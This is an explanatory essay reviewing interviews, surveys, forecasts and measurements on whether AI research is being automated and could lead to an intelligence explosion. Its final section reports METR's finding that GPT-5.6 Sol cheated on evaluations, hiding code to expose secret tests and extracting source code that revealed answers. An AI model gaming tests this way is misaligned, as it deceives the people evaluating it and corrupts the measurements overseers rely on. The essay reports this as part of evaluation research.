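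Only two participants clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, though elsewhere in the paper Field and colleagues write that all but one accepted that AI might improve itself. The small discrepancy shows how much these counts depend on a reader's interpretation of a long conversation.

Seventeen participants expected AI to get better at programming first, then to take over parts of research, and finally to run whole projects. They were less sure about the last stage. Eleven mentioned computing power as a possible limit and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, since it is easy to produce many. A PhD student said that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, while machine-learning models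 tend to learn what is typical. Even experts with decades of experience struggle to pick out the valuable ideas.

The same student doubted that language models could produce groundbreaking ideas, but expected AI to significantly improve training methods within a year or two. A simple count of believers and sceptics would hide this mix of views. Likewise, one company researcher rejected what he saw as an "all or nothing" picture of self-improvement, which he thought was already happening gradually.

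Many participants could say what would change their minds, and they were much more specific than Kruel's respondents. Hayes had told Kruel that AI had no milestones, and Hector Levesque had named reading comprehension at the level of a ten-year-old. In 2025 a professor in China suggested an AI that could write 10,000 lines of entirely correct code, enough to rewrite most of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. A researcher at a non-profit suggested an AI that could train a modest language model with almost no help. Another participant wanted to see AI judge research ideas in a field it had not trained on.

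A company researcher was watching for AI that could do tasks that take people 40 hours. He thought this was perhaps five doublings in task length away. If each doubling took four months, as he assumed, AI would reach that point in 20 months, in spring 2027.

### Why companies and universities differ

Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. One professor, however, saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work, because he thought much of it was a huge search through possible settings for a model.

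The participants gave several explanations for the divide. Some academics thought talking about an intelligence explosion was bad for a career. One said that people who raised it risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a company researcher thought academics feared losing funding. A professor said scepticism was part of academic culture, where people who don't criticise seem not to know enough. The field also has a long record of broken promises. Company researchers, by contrast, said their leaders encouraged them to discuss self-improvement at work.

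Another explanation was experience. A former company researcher said people inside the companies remembered what systems could do two and four years earlier, and which arguments against further progress had turned out to be false. Participants also mentioned selection, saying that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for the companies. Sceptics added that companies depend on investors and so have a reason to exaggerate.

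If company researchers believe in rapid progress because of their pay and colleagues, some should become more doubtful after they leave, whereas a belief based on what they have seen should last longer. The four participants who had left frontier companies had mixed views on how clear the path was. Four people are too few to show which explanation is right, and they may have left because they already disagreed.

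Fear of ridicule would also have affected Kruel's interviews more than Field's, because Kruel published most answers under the respondents' names, while Field kept participants anonymous and let them check their quotations. This difference alone might explain some of the change in tone since 2011.

Field and colleagues also heard that researchers in China, Germany and Britain were more sceptical than those in Silicon Valley. The professor from China said that Chinese companies were mainly interested in applications and making money. Field and colleagues call this part of their findings speculative because it rests on so few people.

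### What the 2025 study can show

The sample was not random, and Field and colleagues do not claim to have found a consensus. This caution is necessary because the response rate was low. The 20 people who ranked automated research among the worst risks were 11% of those invited. The true share among all the invited researchers could be anywhere from 11%, if everyone who declined would have disagreed, to 97%, if they all would have agreed.

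Field alone devised the categories for sorting what people said, so nobody can tell whether a second reader would have sorted the transcripts the same way. For the charts of participants' positions, Field and colleagues had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, read the transcripts one at a time and classify each person, with an option for unclear cases. Some participants worked at frontier AI companies, and Anthropic is one of these companies. This doesn't imply that the classification was biased, but a human check on a few transcripts would have been easy and useful to report.

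According to the paper's abstract, 17 participants expected growing secrecy. In the body, 20 participants gave a clear answer about what companies would do with AI that can speed up research. Half expected companies to keep such systems internal, a fifth expected public release, and the rest thought it would depend on factors such as the company or the government. The abstract's figure may include some of the people with these mixed views.

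The order of the questions may have mattered too. Before asking about an intelligence explosion, Field asked participants about *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from roughly human-level to superintelligent within a year. Participants who had not read it heard a summary. This could have made an explosion seem more familiar, or led participants who rejected that scenario to reject slower versions too. The interview script and the paper also define an intelligence explosion differently. The script describes growth "beyond our comprehension", while the paper describes exponential growth. Steady exponential growth corresponds to an r of exactly 1 in the simple growth model, so a participant could expect exponential growth and still doubt the version in the script.

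Field and colleagues describe two smaller studies with narrower questions. In 2024, Owen interviewed eight researchers for Epoch AI about the tasks that make up AI research and when AI might be able to do them. Leibowich, Jurkovic and Davidson asked five researchers to imagine that AI had fully automated AI research, and to say where progress would speed up and where bottlenecks would remain. This is a good way to learn about bottlenecks, but it can't show whether the five expected full automation, because the interviewers told them to assume it.

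For *Interviews on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims*, AI Impacts interviewed only people who were concerned about AI risk and spent at least some of their working time trying to reduce it. AI Impacts acknowledges that such people know the evidence well but have an incentive to overrate it. It advises readers to treat the interviews as a collection of evidence for the claims, not as an unbiased review.

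### What changed between the two sets of interviews

Several of Kruel's respondents treated an intelligence explosion as science fiction and disputed the terms of the question. In 2025, all but two participants were comfortable discussing it as a natural consequence of automating AI research, though they disagreed about when and how fast it would happen. The objections had also become more practical. The 2025 participants could easily have made Hall's remark that science is short of experiments, not intelligence, but few would have objected, as Hayes did, only that useful self-modification had never been demonstrated.

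The two samples can't show that expert opinion moved a long way towards the idea of an intelligence explosion, because they contain different kinds of people. Kruel wrote mostly to established academics from across AI and neighbouring fields. Field looked for people who worked at frontier companies or had published on self-improvement and related subjects.

Suppose, for example, that 10% of established academics and 80% of specialists in self-improving AI thought an explosion plausible in both 2011 and 2025. A study of the academics in 2011 and the specialists in 2025 would seem to show a rise from 10% to 80%, although neither group's views had changed. The questions also differed, since Kruel asked for probabilities and Field held open conversations. Sending Kruel's questions to the same respondents again would measure any change much better.

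There is even less to compare on friendly AI. Field's 14 main questions covered how AI might automate research, what companies would do with such systems, and the risks and possible rules, but not whether people could give an AI the right goals. Participants came closest to that topic when they discussed "red lines", limits that should trigger a strong response from companies or governments if an AI crosses them. A forecasting researcher warned that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger it is meant to prevent. This is the same problem that proxy goals have, but it arises here in rules for companies.

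## Surveys of AI researchers

The interviewers reached a few dozen people at a time. Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, has surveyed far more AI researchers, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, asking nearly the same questions each time. One question is about the intelligence explosion, and a few others are about the problem that friendly AI is supposed to solve.

### Who took part

Grace and her co-workers listed everyone who had recently published at certain leading venues, rather than picking experts by reputation. They then searched for email addresses and wrote to each person separately. In 2016 and 2022 the venues were NeurIPS and ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. The 2022 list included only a random half of the authors, because another survey covered the other half. In 2023 the team added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal, JMLR.

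| Survey | Researchers contacted | Replies | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,634 authors from two venues | 352 | 21% |
| 2022 | About 4,271 authors from two venues | 738 | 17% |
| 2023 | 18,459 authors from six venues | 2,778 | 15% |
| December 2024 | 19,874 authors from six venues | 2,052 | 10% |

The 2016 figures come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the paper on that survey, and the 2022 figures come from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2023 survey. Grace published the 2024 survey only in September 2026, and its figures here come from a Hungarian press account, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The team removed people who had replied to the 2024 survey but should not have been on the list, which left 1,580 respondents.

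The invitations were deliberately vague, and in 2023 they gave the topic as "the future of AI progress". That year the team first offered 5% of the list $50 for taking part and another 5% nothing. The group offered money responded much more often, so the team extended the offer to everyone. Each person saw only a random selection of the questions, so far fewer people answered any one question than the totals in the table.

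Most respondents are outside experts by the standard used here, but the people who wrote the questions are less detached. Open Philanthropy, which had also funded MIRI, helped pay for the work, and in 2022 Grace sent some invitations under MIRI's logo. She tried several logos, and 8–9% of people answered the first email with each.

### The intelligence explosion question

Grace asked respondents how likely a short argument, attributed to "some people", was to be "broadly correct". According to the argument, if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI. This feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years.

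The question is therefore about the pace of technology in general, not superhuman AI. A respondent could agree while imagining millions of AI systems that do research but are no smarter than people. Another could expect AI to become superhuman within months and still disagree, because new drugs and aircraft need years of trials. The argument also assumes that AI can do AI research, which is the first part of the intelligence explosion claim. Someone who thinks this will never happen could still find the rest of the reasoning sound. The word "could" also makes the argument easier to accept than a forecast that the feedback will have this effect.

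AI Impacts published these answers:

| Year | Quite unlikely (0–20%) | Unlikely (21–40%) | About even (41–60%) | Likely (61–80%) | Quite likely (81–100%) | About even or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 25% | 24% | 22% | 17% | 12% | 51% |
| 2022 | 20% | 26% | 21% | 26% | 7% | 54% |

The answers don't quite support the summary people sometimes give, that half of AI researchers think the argument is at least 50% likely to be right. Someone who put the chance at 42% had to choose "about even". In 2022, the share who would have said 50% or more could be anything from 33%, if everyone who chose "about even" was below 50%, to 54%, if nobody was. For 2016, the range is 29% to 51%.

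The answers also don't show that opinion changed between the two surveys. "Likely" gained nine points, but "quite likely" lost five. A question on safety research got 263 answers in 2022, and with a sample that size, chance alone can shift a result by about six points in either direction.

The share of respondents who answered "about even" or higher in 2023 is usually given as 53%. In the main text of their journal paper, Grace and colleagues report only the median answer, which was again "about even", and leave the fuller results to an appendix. That median means at least half of the respondents chose "about even" or higher, which makes 53% plausible but doesn't confirm it. Portfolio's account of the 2024 survey covers dates and risks but not this question.

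### How soon after human-level AI

Two more questions did ask for forecasts of what would follow "high-level machine intelligence", which Grace defined as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The table gives the median answers, which were the same in 2022 and 2023.

| Event | Within 2 years of high-level machine intelligence | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
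| Global technological improvement speeds up dramatically, for example tenfold | 20% | 80% |
| Machines are vastly better than people at all professions | 10% | 60% |

The 2016 medians were identical except for the last one, which was 50%. Grace and colleagues concluded that the median participant did not expect an intelligence explosion but gave the possibility substantial credence. This is fair, though it may make readers think that most respondents doubted the acceleration. The median respondent strongly expected a tenfold speed-up, giving it an 80% chance within thirty years, but doubted that it would come within two. Thirty years would give people much more time to react than the Institute feared.

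The two-year answers are hard to interpret, however, because the two years begin only when machines can do every task better than people, including surgery and folding laundry. An intelligence explosion could begin much earlier, once AI can do AI research, and could be over by the time machines surpass people at the last remaining task. A respondent who expected this sequence might give a low chance of a dramatic speed-up in those two years because it would already have happened.

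The second event is also broader than it sounds, because "vastly better" in the question could mean either vastly more capable or vastly cheaper. A machine only slightly better than a good lawyer would count if it cost a thousandth as much.

Grace also asked researchers how much less AI would have progressed over the past decade with less research effort or a smaller drop in hardware prices. In 2022 the median respondent thought that half as much researcher effort would have meant 25% less progress. If the same proportion held for increases, doubling the effort would raise progress by a third, and a tenfold speed-up would take about 260 times the effort. AI might supply that many researchers, but not the computing power for their experiments. The median respondent thought progress would have been 60% lower if hardware had become only 5 times cheaper instead of 20 times.

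That is a fourfold change in price, so it should be compared with cutting effort to a quarter, which by the same rule would have reduced progress by 44%. In the 2016 survey the medians were 30% for effort and 50% for hardware, and by the same calculation the two were about equally important. So respondents in 2022 seem to have given computing power more weight relative to researchers than respondents in 2016 did, which is a reason to doubt that extra AI researchers alone would bring an intelligence explosion. These are guesses about the past, though, and only about 70 people answered each question in 2016.

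Unlike these questions, a poll by the news site Cybernews in early October 2026 used the term "recursive self-improvement". According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, the poll defined it as a system helping to create a better version of itself, which can then continue the process with little human involvement. Of 103 researchers, 26% said it already existed, 21% expected it within two years, 35% expected it in three to 25 years, and 3% said it would never happen. With so few respondents, the 26% could easily be off by nine points either way. The definition doesn't require each round to be faster than the last, so the researchers who said it existed were not saying that an intelligence explosion had begun.

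### Russell's version of the goal problem

The surveys come closest to friendly AI in three questions about an argument by Stuart Russell. He argues that the danger comes from machines that are very good at making decisions, whether or not they are conscious. The objective people give such a machine may not match human values, which are very hard to pin down, and the machine will prefer to keep running and to acquire resources. It will also often push whatever the objective leaves out to an extreme, so that, in Russell's words, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

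AI Impacts gives the full answers for 2022:

| Question | Answers, from lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| Is this an important problem? | Not a real problem 4%, not important 14%, moderately important 24%, very important 37%, among the most important in the field 21% |
| How hard is it compared with other problems in AI? | Much easier 5%, easier 9%, as hard 29%, harder 31%, much harder 26% |
| How valuable is work on it today, compared with other problems in AI? | Much less 10%, less 30%, as valuable 33%, more 19%, much more 8% |

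The 2023 answers were similar, with 54% calling the problem very important or among the most important and 57% calling it harder or much harder than others. Between 2016 and 2022, the share of respondents who thought the problem at least moderately important rose from about two-thirds to 82%, and the share who thought it at least as valuable to work on as other problems rose from a third to 60%.

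Most of these researchers therefore agreed with the Institute that the problem is real and difficult, but they were much less convinced that people should already be working on it. Pei Wang similarly told Muehlhauser that research on friendly AI was premature.

The three questions do not address most of the friendly AI claim. A researcher who expects a solution in ten years and one who thinks a solution is impossible can both answer "much harder". None of the questions covers whether people could write down suitable goals or train them into a machine, whether such goals would survive self-modification, whether anyone could prove a system safe, or how likely researchers are to solve the problem before the first machines that need a solution. Respondents also had no way to indicate that they accepted one premise of Russell's argument, that human values are hard to specify, but doubted the other,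 that machines would seek resources.

Other survey questions help only a little. In 2022 the median respondent gave a 10% chance that human inability to control advanced AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. That estimate combines the chance of failing to give AI good goals with the chance that AI becomes powerful enough for the failure to matter. In 2023, 61% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that users of typical leading AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for the systems' choices. If users can't know those reasons, it would be hard to check a machine's goals by asking it.

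In 2024, according to Portfolio, 46% and 43% of respondents thought that two scenarios, powerful AI with badly set goals and AI causing a catastrophe, deserved substantial or extreme concern. The figure for AI spreading false information was 83%. Grace and colleagues pointed out about the same question in 2023 that the answers don't show whether a scenario seemed concerning because it was likely or because it would be disastrous.

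The share of respondents who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 69% in 2022 and 72% in 2024. Yet in 2023, 55% said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Someone can hold both views by thinking that the public worries about the wrong risks while the field neglects the real ones. When Grace asked in 2016 what the main misunderstandings were, 74 people described some. Only five of them mentioned the expectation of sudden or surprising events, the misunderstanding closest to the intelligence explosion.

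### The people who did not answer

Most criticism of the surveys has been about a different result, the median estimate of a 5% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad. Scientific American published one such criticism under the headline *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Grace answered her critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025. Her replies are good, but they don't fully apply to the intelligence explosion question.

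Grace replied to the objection that too few people answered by saying that 15% is normal or better for a survey of this kind. An analysis of 199 surveys led her to expect about 10% for a list of more than 20,000 people, and a similar survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues got 4%. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) supports her reply. It recruited authors from the same six venues and also paid about $50, and its final sample was 6.2% of the people invited. But a normal response rate doesn't mean the people who answered were typical. The refusals Kruel received showed that researchers have many reasons for not answering, and some of those reasons correlate with particular opinions.

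Paul Christiano, commenting on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), calculated that if researchers worried about AI are three times as likely to answer as others, and 40% of respondents give at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similar, the true share is only about 20%. Under the same assumption, the 54% of respondents who rated the intelligence explosion argument "about even" or higher in 2022 would correspond to 28% of the people invited.

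Grace thinks a bias that large is implausible, and she has evidence:

- The invitation did not mention risk, so most people could not have known what they were accepting or refusing.
- About 15% of those who opened the 2023 survey left without answering anything, and they could have seen only the first three pages.
- Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end.
- Only 10% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had thought about it little or very little, the median chance of extinction or something similar was still 5%.

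The last point is the strongest. People who have hardly thought about a subject are unlikely to have answered a survey out of interest in it, so enthusiasts probably don't account for the 5%.

The median on the intelligence explosion argument is less secure because the answers were evenly divided. If people who found the argument plausible were 17% more likely to respond than those who did not, correcting for this would lower the 2022 median from "about even" to "unlikely". The label would change much more than the substance, since an estimate of 39% is hardly different from one of 41%. Grace's evidence about people finishing the survey is also from 2023. Only 73% of respondents finished in 2022, the latest year for which the answers above are broken down by category. The anonymised data are public, so anyone could repeat her check on people who had thought little about the subject, using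 the intelligence explosion answers instead.

The 2023 survey also had some bias in the other direction. Grace and colleagues looked up 369 people who responded and 589 who did not. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average. In interviews by Field and colleagues, company researchers were more likely than academics to expect rapid self-improvement, so a survey with too few of them probably understates support for the idea.

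The choice of venues makes this worse, because the leading AI companies publish less and less at the conferences that supply the names. Portfolio reports that Grace and her co-workers think this left the companies' researchers underrepresented in 2024. Adding these researchers would barely move the median, because they are a small share of everyone who publishes on AI. But their absence matters more than that share would imply, because they have seen the newest systems. Adding the four extra venues in 2023 made little difference, since people who published there gave much the same answers as those from NeurIPS and ICML.

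### How much the wording matters

Grace tests her questions by asking some of them in several ways, and the answers can change a lot with the wording. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), some respondents estimated how many years it would take until there was a 50% chance that machines could do the job of an AI researcher, and their median answer was 50 years. Others estimated the chance that this would happen within 50 years, and their median answer was 10%.

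In the same survey, respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task in 40 years but at the job of an AI researcher in 50, which is a contradiction because "every task" includes AI research. Asking about all occupations instead of all tasks has always produced much later dates. The estimated year for a 50% chance was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations in the 2023 survey, and 2042 and 2098 in the 2024 survey. Grace and colleagues wrote that they did not know the reason for the gap.

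The extinction questions had a similar problem in 2022. Respondents gave a median probability of 5% to AI causing extinction or permanent disempowerment in any way, and 10% to the same outcome caused by loss of control, which is only one of the ways it could happen. A different random group of about 150 people answered each version, so the difference may be due to chance. A scenario with a stated cause may also seem more likely because it is easier to imagine.

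Grace accepts that experts' predictions are inconsistent and unreliable, and advises treating them as rough estimates. She argues that they are still useful because the surveys disproved the frequent claim that nobody who works in AI is worried. The surveys also show that AI researchers as a group don't dismiss the argument for an intelligence explosion, even though the exact percentages aren't reliable. In both 2016 and 2022, a quarter or fewer of respondents thought the argument was quite unlikely to be right.

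### Experts in AI and experts in forecasting

The remaining criticism is that knowing how AI works doesn't make someone good at predicting its future. Grace and colleagues agreed that specialists often forecast badly in their own fields. One response is to survey skilled forecasters too and check how accurate all the forecasts turn out to be.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asks AI experts, members of the public and experienced forecasters for specific, measurable predictions and later checks them, according to *Bloomberg* coverage on Insider.gr. Some of the forecasters are "superforecasters", people with unusually good records on earlier questions. In FRI's first large tournament, in 2022, superforecasters put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and AI experts put it at 3%.

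No one can score those answers yet, but some of the tournament's shorter-term questions have been settled. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached it in July 2025. Both groups were too cautious, and the superforecasters, who are known for good forecasting, did worse than the subject experts. One event can't show that either group is badly calibrated, since unlikely events sometimes happen.

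FRI now runs a standing group of experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. According to Portfolio, its median expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do. The public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of the panel's forecasts. The experts expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, while the public's median forecast was 10%.

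Working hours measure how widely people use AI, so an expert could give a low figure and still expect AI research to speed up sharply inside a few companies. The Olympiad result is also a reason not to assume the more cautious forecasters are right, although the experts who made the 2022 forecasts may not be the ones on the current panel.

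## Measurements of AI systems

Surveys record what people expect of AI. Researchers can also test AI systems to see how much AI research they can do, whether progress has sped up, and whether the systems do what people intend. The AI companies hold much of the best data and have a stake in what it seems to show, so it matters who made each measurement.

### METR's time horizon

The most widely quoted measure of how much work AI can do is METR's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it as the time people typically need for tasks that an AI system completes half the time. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then has an AI system attempt each task six times and fits a curve to the results. A simple curve of this kind is

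p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With h = 4 hours and b = 1, the system would succeed at 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can complete, not how long it can work alone. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI systems are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. The people METR times are new to each task, so an expert who knew the project would often be quicker. The 50% success rate is an average, and results vary from task to task. On tasks close to GPT-5's horizon of about two hours, the model always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest.

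In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a larger set of 228 tasks and recalculated how fast the horizon was growing. The last column of the table follows from the doubling times.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 onwards | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 onwards | 89 days | 17 times |

Doubling times would keep getting shorter early in an intelligence explosion, but they could also shorten because companies are spending more on training, especially on programming problems, where a computer can check the answers. The 89-day figure also depends on the tasks used. It was 109 days with METR's older tasks, so changing the tasks shortened it by almost a fifth.

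The horizon rose from about two hours for OpenAI's o3 to more than five for Claude Opus 4.5. If it had stayed at an hour or two while companies kept spending more, that would have counted against the first part of the intelligence explosion claim, that AI systems can do AI research. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that in January she had guessed the best system would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. METR, where she now works, then estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at around 12 hours, and by early March she thought her guess was much too low.

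By then METR was running out of hard enough tasks. To measure a system's horizon, it needs many tasks that the system fails. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of these and estimated the rest. As a result, the 95% range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR said people should take the warnings about "extremely noisy" results literally, in a post quoted by the newsletter Understanding AI. METR now warns that any figure above 16 hours is unreliable. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* therefore gives METR's result for the later Claude Mythos Preview as "at least" 16 hours. A stronger system could get much the same result, so METR's older tasks can no longer show whether progress is speeding up.

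### What the companies report

Anthropic began publishing its own measure in September 2026. The measure uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI does nothing, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, where Anthropic says AI "leads", it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

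If the share had stayed near 1% as models improved, that would have counted against the prediction that AI will take over AI research. However, Anthropic derived the figures from its own Slack messages and other internal records, and outsiders can't check how it classified them. The index also measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done, so it would rise even if supervising Claude took a researcher as long as doing the job alone.

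OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern" by September. It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over the previous six months, though, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge which tasks had succeeded and left out those with an uncertain outcome.

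Two months later OpenAI had newer figures, which appear in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*:

| Time a person would need | Done without human help in March 2026 | Done without human help in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

This is fast progress, but a system like this still can't run a long project. Suppose a project consists of five of the longer tasks in a row, each with an independent 35% chance of needing no help. The whole project would then go through without help about once in 190 attempts, compared with once in 27,000 at the March rate. The figures also vary by type of work. OpenAI's agents managed 79% of the work of monitoring training runs by themselves, but only 25% of the work of writing the software that runs finished models.

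The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such data show METR's chart is misleading. Real research tasks are messier than METR's, and the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of the chart predict. METR partly agrees, since it has found that AI does worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests. But OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to give the agents, and OpenAI says they now delegate higher-level work. If they give the agents harder tasks as the agents improve, the success rate will understate the improvement.

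### A test on unpublished research

Most tests of AI research ability give the AI a number to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how AI would do without one. They took the central questions of two papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference but not yet published. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data is given an unfamiliar kind of data.

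Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 of model usage, and graphics processors for experiments. It was asked to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the two resulting papers and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The AI did all the engineering with very little technical help. It reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected it to get stuck on errors it couldn't fix. Its first ideas were also reasonable, and the reviewers noted that these ideas resembled their own early approaches.

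The AI did much worse at deciding what to do when an idea failed. In the personas project, it had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other project, it tried six approaches on small or artificial datasets, rejected them all within 14 hours and never looked for another, though it had 110 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could work. One reviewer called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same faults during the project, and the AI responded by adding caveats. It finished both projects with more than half of its $3,000 unspent.

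These rejections count against the claim that AI can already do all of AI research. But they are only two cases, and the reviewers, who had answered the same questions in their own way, knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the main researchers also acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. When the team repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, many of the same failures appeared, so the choice of model doesn't explain the result. It's less clear how much the result matters for an intelligence explosion because, as Kirgis and colleagues point out, nobody knows how much progress at the leading companies depends on open-ended research and how much comes from improving known scores.

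METR found a similar weakness a few months later. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presented METR's latest evaluations of public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Progress on tasks with checkable answers was still exponential. But when METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

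### Whether research has sped up

The third part of the intelligence explosion claim is that the feedback speeds up progress. METR tested this more directly than anyone had before. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, it worked inside Anthropic, where it saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but considered this figure very uncertain. If both estimates are right, the use of AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level.

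If the pace had stayed the same despite all the work that Claude had taken over, that would have strongly supported the critics who expect bottlenecks. METR's lower estimate of 1.3 isn't far from an unchanged pace, but its central estimate is the best evidence so far that the feedback has begun to matter. It doesn't show that the feedback sustains itself, which would require the pace to keep rising, from two times to four and beyond, without faster growth in computing power. The estimates have gone up over time. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's documents put the speed-up at no less than 1.5 for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 for Haiku 5.5. But METR's higher figure comes from including unreleased models, so the sequence is weak evidence on whether the pace was still increasing.

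METR also doubted the measurement, because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may overstate the improvement, and because progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about the possible obstacles several times and has little confidence in this conclusion. The report is also hard for outsiders to evaluate, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and, according to METR, removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Toner and colleagues had warned earlier in the year that public knowledge of automated research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to disclose.

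Anthropic's employees thought they were getting much more than a twofold speed-up. In informal Slack polls, some estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR called the polls very weak evidence. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* had already questioned Anthropic's use of staff surveys. People may misjudge how much time they save, and even if they don't, making each programmer 12 times faster doesn't make the whole company 12 times faster.

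A rough calculation shows why. Suppose that AI does the 26% of the work it leads in a tenth of the time, that the 64% on which it collaborates goes twice as fast, and that the remaining 10% takes as long as before. The total time falls to

0.26 × 0.1 + 0.64 × 0.5 + 0.10 = 0.446

of what it was, which makes research about 2.2 times as fast. Making the AI-led work instantaneous would raise this only to 2.4 times. Further gains have to come mostly from the work that still involves people. The speeds here are invented, but they show that METR's estimate and Anthropic's index can both be right.

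Some bottlenecks in using AI to speed up AI research are already visible. At Anthropic, human review of code became the constraint once Claude was writing most of it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. At OpenAI, high-level planning makes up only a tiny part of what the agents produce, and people still decide which results to pursue. OpenAI's researchers are running more experiments than ever, but the company's computing power has also grown a lot, so AI can't account for all of the increase. OpenAI expects computing power to become a more important limit as other limits disappear.

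Better measurements would cover the whole research process. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking, among other things, how much of a company's research spending goes to capital instead of labour, and whether automation speeds up safety research as much as everything else. Anthropic has published one figure of this kind, reporting that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety.

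### Cheating on tests

The most useful measurements for friendly AI come from cases where a system can get a high score without doing what people wanted. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same standard software. In one task, the model's trial submissions contained code it had hidden there to expose the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer.

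The cheating made the time horizon almost meaningless:

| How METR counted detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The top of the middle range is more than five years of full-time work. METR didn't consider any of these numbers robust, and relied on other benchmarks and the general trend to conclude that the model couldn't fully automate AI research. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) likewise concludes that no GPT-5.6 model reached the company's "High" threshold for self-improvement. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post, but METR said this had not changed its conclusions.

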